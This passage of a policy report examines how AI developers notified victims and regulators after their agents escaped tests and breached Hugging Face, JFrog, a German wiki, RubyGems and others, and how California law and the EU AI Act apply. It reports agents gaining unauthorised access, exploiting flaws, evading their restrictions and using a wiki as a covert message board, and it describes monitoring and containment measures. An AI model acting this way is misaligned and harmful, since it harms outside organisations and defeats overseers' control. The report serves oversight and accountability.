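Snow's answer shows that the Office thought OpenAI had no duty to report, but the company may have filed a report anyway, since companies may report events that fall below the threshold. The Office takes these reports through a confidential channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

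A duty to report might not have helped Hugging Face much. A 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 4 August, two weeks after its public disclosure. A report would have been more valuable in the spring. If the law had covered an agent's unauthorised access to the internet, and the 15 days had started with what OpenAI staff saw around 26 May, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. For such a report to help, the law would have to cover near misses, and the Office would need somebody who could see why the report mattered.

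State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen the current law. The Next Web reported that breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the current law either.

### How long others waited

Other companies besides Hugging Face were affected. The table shows the number of days from the first known event to the first dated notice or public statement. A victim may have received a private warning earlier, particularly where the date used is the publication date.

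| Case | First event | First dated notice or statement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, whose software OpenAI's agents exploited | 26 June | OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July | 10 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 9 days |
| A customer of the cloud company Modal | 9 July | Modal confirmed the case publicly on 28 July | 19 days |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 84 days |
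| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | Tests dating back to April | Anthropic published on 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest tests |

Early reports can misidentify the victim, as happened with Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal as a second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Hugging Face then corrected its own timeline to clarify that Modal's platform was intact and the agents had entered through a customer's unprotected application. A coordinator would need to contact both Modal and its customer, since Modal could reach the customer but only the customer could secure the application.

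Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to badly configured evaluations. Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in the same period. The timing suggests that the publicity around Hugging Face prompted other developers to check their records or to publish what they already knew. In either case, one public disclosure would have done more to bring incidents to light than the reporting channels had.

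In the Australian case, TechRadar counts the delay in notification from the date of the event. This is harsh on a developer that did not know about the event, but the owner of a compromised system is exposed from the first day and cannot look for a problem that nobody has mentioned.

### OpenAI's rules for telling others

In September OpenAI explained when it would notify outsiders about what it calls misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by its models that nobody approved. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, it sends a notice in three situations:

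- a model may have got past an organisation's security controls
- a model may have made an online service harder to reach or unavailable
- misaligned behaviour had some other negative effect on an outside website or service

The third situation makes the policy broader than most definitions of a security incident. It can include what OpenAI calls agent spam, such as agents using a public wiki as a message board and leaving others to clean it up. Such cases involve no intruder in the usual sense and little damage, but the wiki's owner would want to know about them.

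By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were affected. OpenAI generally withholds the names of those it notifies to protect them from embarrassment, though they are free to publish the information themselves. The public therefore learns about a particular case only if the victim, OpenAI or a journalist reveals it.

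The notices go to the organisations affected. A government department hears about an incident because an agent interfered with its website, not because it is responsible for AI safety. OpenAI's technical report mentions various failed attempts to break into systems, but an organisation whose defences held may hear nothing. Knowing about these near misses would help a body trying to work out what agents are likely to attack next.

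OpenAI has set much stricter targets inside the company. Software now reads the models' written reasoning during training and tests, and is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff on call cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI promises outsiders notices on a "rolling basis", and MeriTalk's account gives no deadline. Its new internal procedure will also specify who at OpenAI decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate".

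OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on a case whose outcome it already knew. It also improved its monitoring tools for the investigation using what it learned from the incident.

Critics had already asked for more than notices to victims. After meeting OpenAI's executives in July, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and wanted the details of the hack released for others to study. OpenAI's later report met much of that request. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was more concerned with the period before the breach, and told Mission Local that what OpenAI had known, and when, was still an open question. A policy on notifying victims does not resolve his concern, because OpenAI still investigates itself and decides what counts as a negative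 effect.

### Whether direct contact was enough

The companies arguably managed well without an intermediary. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw a day after discovering the damage, and told Hugging Face about the agents a day after its own alert. OpenAI and Hugging Face then shared evidence, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline. Delangue praised the collaboration in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. A government office would probably have needed more than a day to take the report, consider it and pass it on.

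But this speed came only after Hugging Face had detected the agents, removed them and disclosed the breach publicly. OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the alert on 19 July. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network triggered that alert, but according to OpenAI, these attacks played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role much later, or only because Hugging Face had traced the attack.

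Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had AI tools to detect intruders, staff who could reconstruct thousands of actions, and computers powerful enough to run a large model. A school or a small charity would have none of these. Even Hugging Face seems to have reacted more slowly than it wanted over a weekend, since it later changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day.

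CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. An incident in May involving a German website became public through Reuters. Direct contact between companies works well once a developer knows what its agents have done, but in 2026 others often found out before the developer did.

An intermediary might have helped most in the four days between Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's call. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when its investigators noticed it. CISA requests network addresses of this kind in its checklist. A response team that received them on 16 July and had a contact at each large AI developer could have asked OpenAI that day whether the server was its own. OpenAI's agents were still active in its network then, and took over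 the cluster three days later.

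## What has been reported to the EU AI Office

The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach before the public did. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. No other body set up to receive AI incident reports has publicly confirmed being told of an incident before the public.

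Article 55 of the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, and a private briefing does not necessarily meet that duty. OpenAI appears to have formally reported the Hugging Face breach. By mid-September it had filed no report on an episode involving RubyGems, a registry of free software. Press accounts conflict on whether it reported that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

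### Formal reports and private briefings

If the officials were right, OpenAI must have told the Commission within about a day of tracing the breach to its agents on 20 July. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for digital policy, confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification. He gave no details.

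Better evidence of a formal report came in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* listed the Hugging Face breach as an incident that OpenAI had reported to the AI Office, and contrasted it with RubyGems. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, also write that OpenAI reported the breach. If the July notification was itself the formal report, OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which would have been 25 July. But the Commission has not published the report or its date, and a cautious company might file a report without accepting that it was required to.

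There is less evidence about Anthropic, and no public record that it made a formal report. One of the officials said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests that the contact had been informal until then. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* described both companies' briefings as voluntary, but that word does not appear in the officials' quoted remarks.

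Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. A Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing passwords. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is not publicly known whether Google told the AI Office sooner.

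| Incident | What the AI Office received | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A notification by 23 July, probably a formal report | Good, though the document is not public |
| Anthropic and three organisations | A private briefing before 30 July | Good for the briefing; no sign of a formal report |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Probably no separate report by 18 September | Conflicting |
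| OpenAI and RubyGems | No formal report by 18 September | Good; a Commission spokesperson confirmed it |
| Google and three companies | Unknown | None |

### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for software developers. They stored results there, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts and does not explain the difference.

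OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Two days later, press reports quoted Regnier as saying that the Commission was fully aware of the incident. He added, as quoted in Spanish by ABC Color, "hemos recibido un informe de incidencia por parte de OpenAI" (we have received an incident report from OpenAI). He does not name the incident in the quoted sentence, but the context suggests that the report was about the wiki, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, interpreted it that way.

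Euractiv reached the opposite conclusion, writing on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. It linked to its earlier coverage of the Commission's warning about incident reports. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it treated the incidents separately and had just asked the Commission about OpenAI's reporting. Regnier's sentence would still be true if he meant the Hugging Face report. Some doubt remains because Euractiv does not attribute its statement about the wiki to a spokesperson.

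The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI could have described the wiki in an update to its report on Hugging Face, which the Code of Practice sometimes allows for similar incidents. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, and neither he nor OpenAI has publicly said which obligation it was meant to satisfy. The date matters because, as The Next Web notes, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented.

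OpenAI may not have been required to report the wiki takeover. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it is hard to say which of the Code's deadlines would apply. The takeover was still a problem for the site's owner, and the AI Office offered no obvious way to raise it. The Office has an online complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. The whistleblower and downstream channels do cover them, but the owner of a hijacked website would not normally qualify to use either.

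### RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry from which Ruby programmers download free software. The researchers also alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI responded that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

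A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent an official incident report. Euractiv paraphrased the spokesperson, so it is unclear whether they meant that OpenAI had broken the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv's headline implies the same, but its article says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

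On OpenAI's account, the episode caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Even on the researchers' account, it may have been only a near miss, which the definition excludes. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident is the most serious of its known incidents and the only one it clearly reported. That interpretation has some basis in the text, but it lets OpenAI judge the seriousness of events that it had not itself made public.

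### Whether the duty covers models under test

The breaches at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests began during evaluations. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report an incident that began during testing.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty in Article 55. He reasons that the exclusion applies because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, and that the duty applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that the AI Office has no clear channel for such cases, and he regards this as a structural gap because developers run their most demanding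 tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, he notes that independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act does not cover development and testing. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent had been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

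The argument for exemption under Article 2(8) is strong when an unreleased model acts alone, but two models took part in the Hugging Face breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and describes only the other model as unreleased. If OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, Article 2(8) would not exempt that model's part in the breach, because the tests did not take place before its release. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but that may not remove the duty to report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes incidents that lead to harm indirectly.

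The wording of Article 55 raises another difficulty for Küsters, because it does not expressly limit the duty to incidents that involve a released model. OpenAI already provides such models, so the Commission could argue that the duty covers everything the company does. Oddly, this reading would require a company with one advanced model on the market to report accidents in all its research, while a newcomer that had released nothing would not have to report the same accident.

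Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians think this breach was reportable but later ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol is one fact that could support their view. If the unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face by itself, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the breach, although the damage would have been the same.

The Commission ties enforcement to the effects of an incident. It told Soares that the obligations on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier said that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An anonymous Commission official was more cautious in October, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce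 in the testing phase," but adding that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the breach affected customers in the EU.

This approach makes practical sense, but it does not follow easily from the text. Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has been released and does not mention where the effects of a test occur. Its last sentence gives the Commission some support, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

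The Commission could argue instead that breaking into another company is not a testing activity. This argument is more persuasive and would leave ordinary laboratory work exempt, but it would not overcome Küsters's point that Article 55 applies only to models on the market.

Four members of the European Parliament reject the Commission's view and warn that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected against accidents in testing. One of them, Brando Benifei, was the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, which gives his reading some weight. The four also regret that the EU dropped its planned AI liability rules, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap.

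Even if the exclusion does not apply, the incident must have caused one of the harms in the definition. Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face breach caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and they doubt that it seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined. At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the breach.

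### From incident reports to demands for information

In September, Regnier warned developers that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that developers must describe their corrective measures precisely. The remark suggests that the AI Office wants to assess what companies plan to do, though the office has not published an assessment of any report.

The Office also requested information on its own initiative. Regnier confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. According to Soares, these focused on how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of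 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission separately pursued companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission did not at first name the recipients, but on 9 October AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews reported that the Office had sent them requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the batch of more than 30 or came later. A formal request puts more pressure on a company than an invitation to share documents, because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

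Some accounts, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), call this an investigation. The New Indian Express, however, describes requests for information as a preliminary step that can lead to investigations. A request does not mean the Office suspects a particular breach of the law.

By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson described the new questions. The Commission wanted to know:

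- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor

Judging by the question about numbers, the Commission did not have a reliable count four months after the first notices, even for the two companies it was watching most closely. According to Euronews, the Commission's independent advisers on the Act's Scientific Panel had already told Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported.

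As of early December there was no public finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act, and no fine or order to restrict a model. Küsters had asked in August for guidance on how to report an incident that begins in a test, but none had been published.

### More a regulator than a coordinator

The AI Office is at an early stage of its work and has so far acted mainly as a regulator. It has questioned companies about their safeguards, told them what it expects of their reports and demanded more when their answers fell short. These are useful steps towards enforcement, but they do not by themselves help another company facing the same kind of attack.

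There are some signs of coordination. On 16 November the Office briefed the AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, on recent developments, including incidents. Two days later, representatives of the member states received a similar technological briefing at the AI Board. These meetings can spread lessons, but they took place four months after the Hugging Face breach and were not designed to deliver urgent technical warnings.

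The requests for information may also have prompted some providers to act. A company that has to explain whether its models can escape from a test has a good reason to check. But its engineers would not learn from the question that OpenAI's agents had escaped through an internal store of software packages, or which traces to look for in their own logs.

The Commission had OpenAI's notification by 23 July and confirmed the requests to other providers 40 days later. There is no public sign that it warned other developers in the meantime, or that it helped Hugging Face contain or investigate the breach. It may have passed on warnings privately, though none of the developers or victims has mentioned one.

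Limited resources may be part of the reason. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). By October the Office employed about 125 people, well below the 200 that the experts behind the Code had recommended for implementing the Act. The Office also waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, partly because of American export controls. If it has to wait that long for access to a model that has escaped, it cannot find the cause in time to warn anyone.

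Some campaigners want the Office to become a tougher regulator. In November, The Future Society, two other non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, because the strictest obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

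Stricter enforcement might bring hidden incidents to light, but it might also make companies less likely to call the Commission early. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, before the powers to fine took effect on 2 August, an official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The only two notices for which the Commission has given a clear arrival date, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also came before then. Two notices are too few to show that the threat of fines has made companies report less, especially as the wiki and RubyGems episodes both began in the spring.
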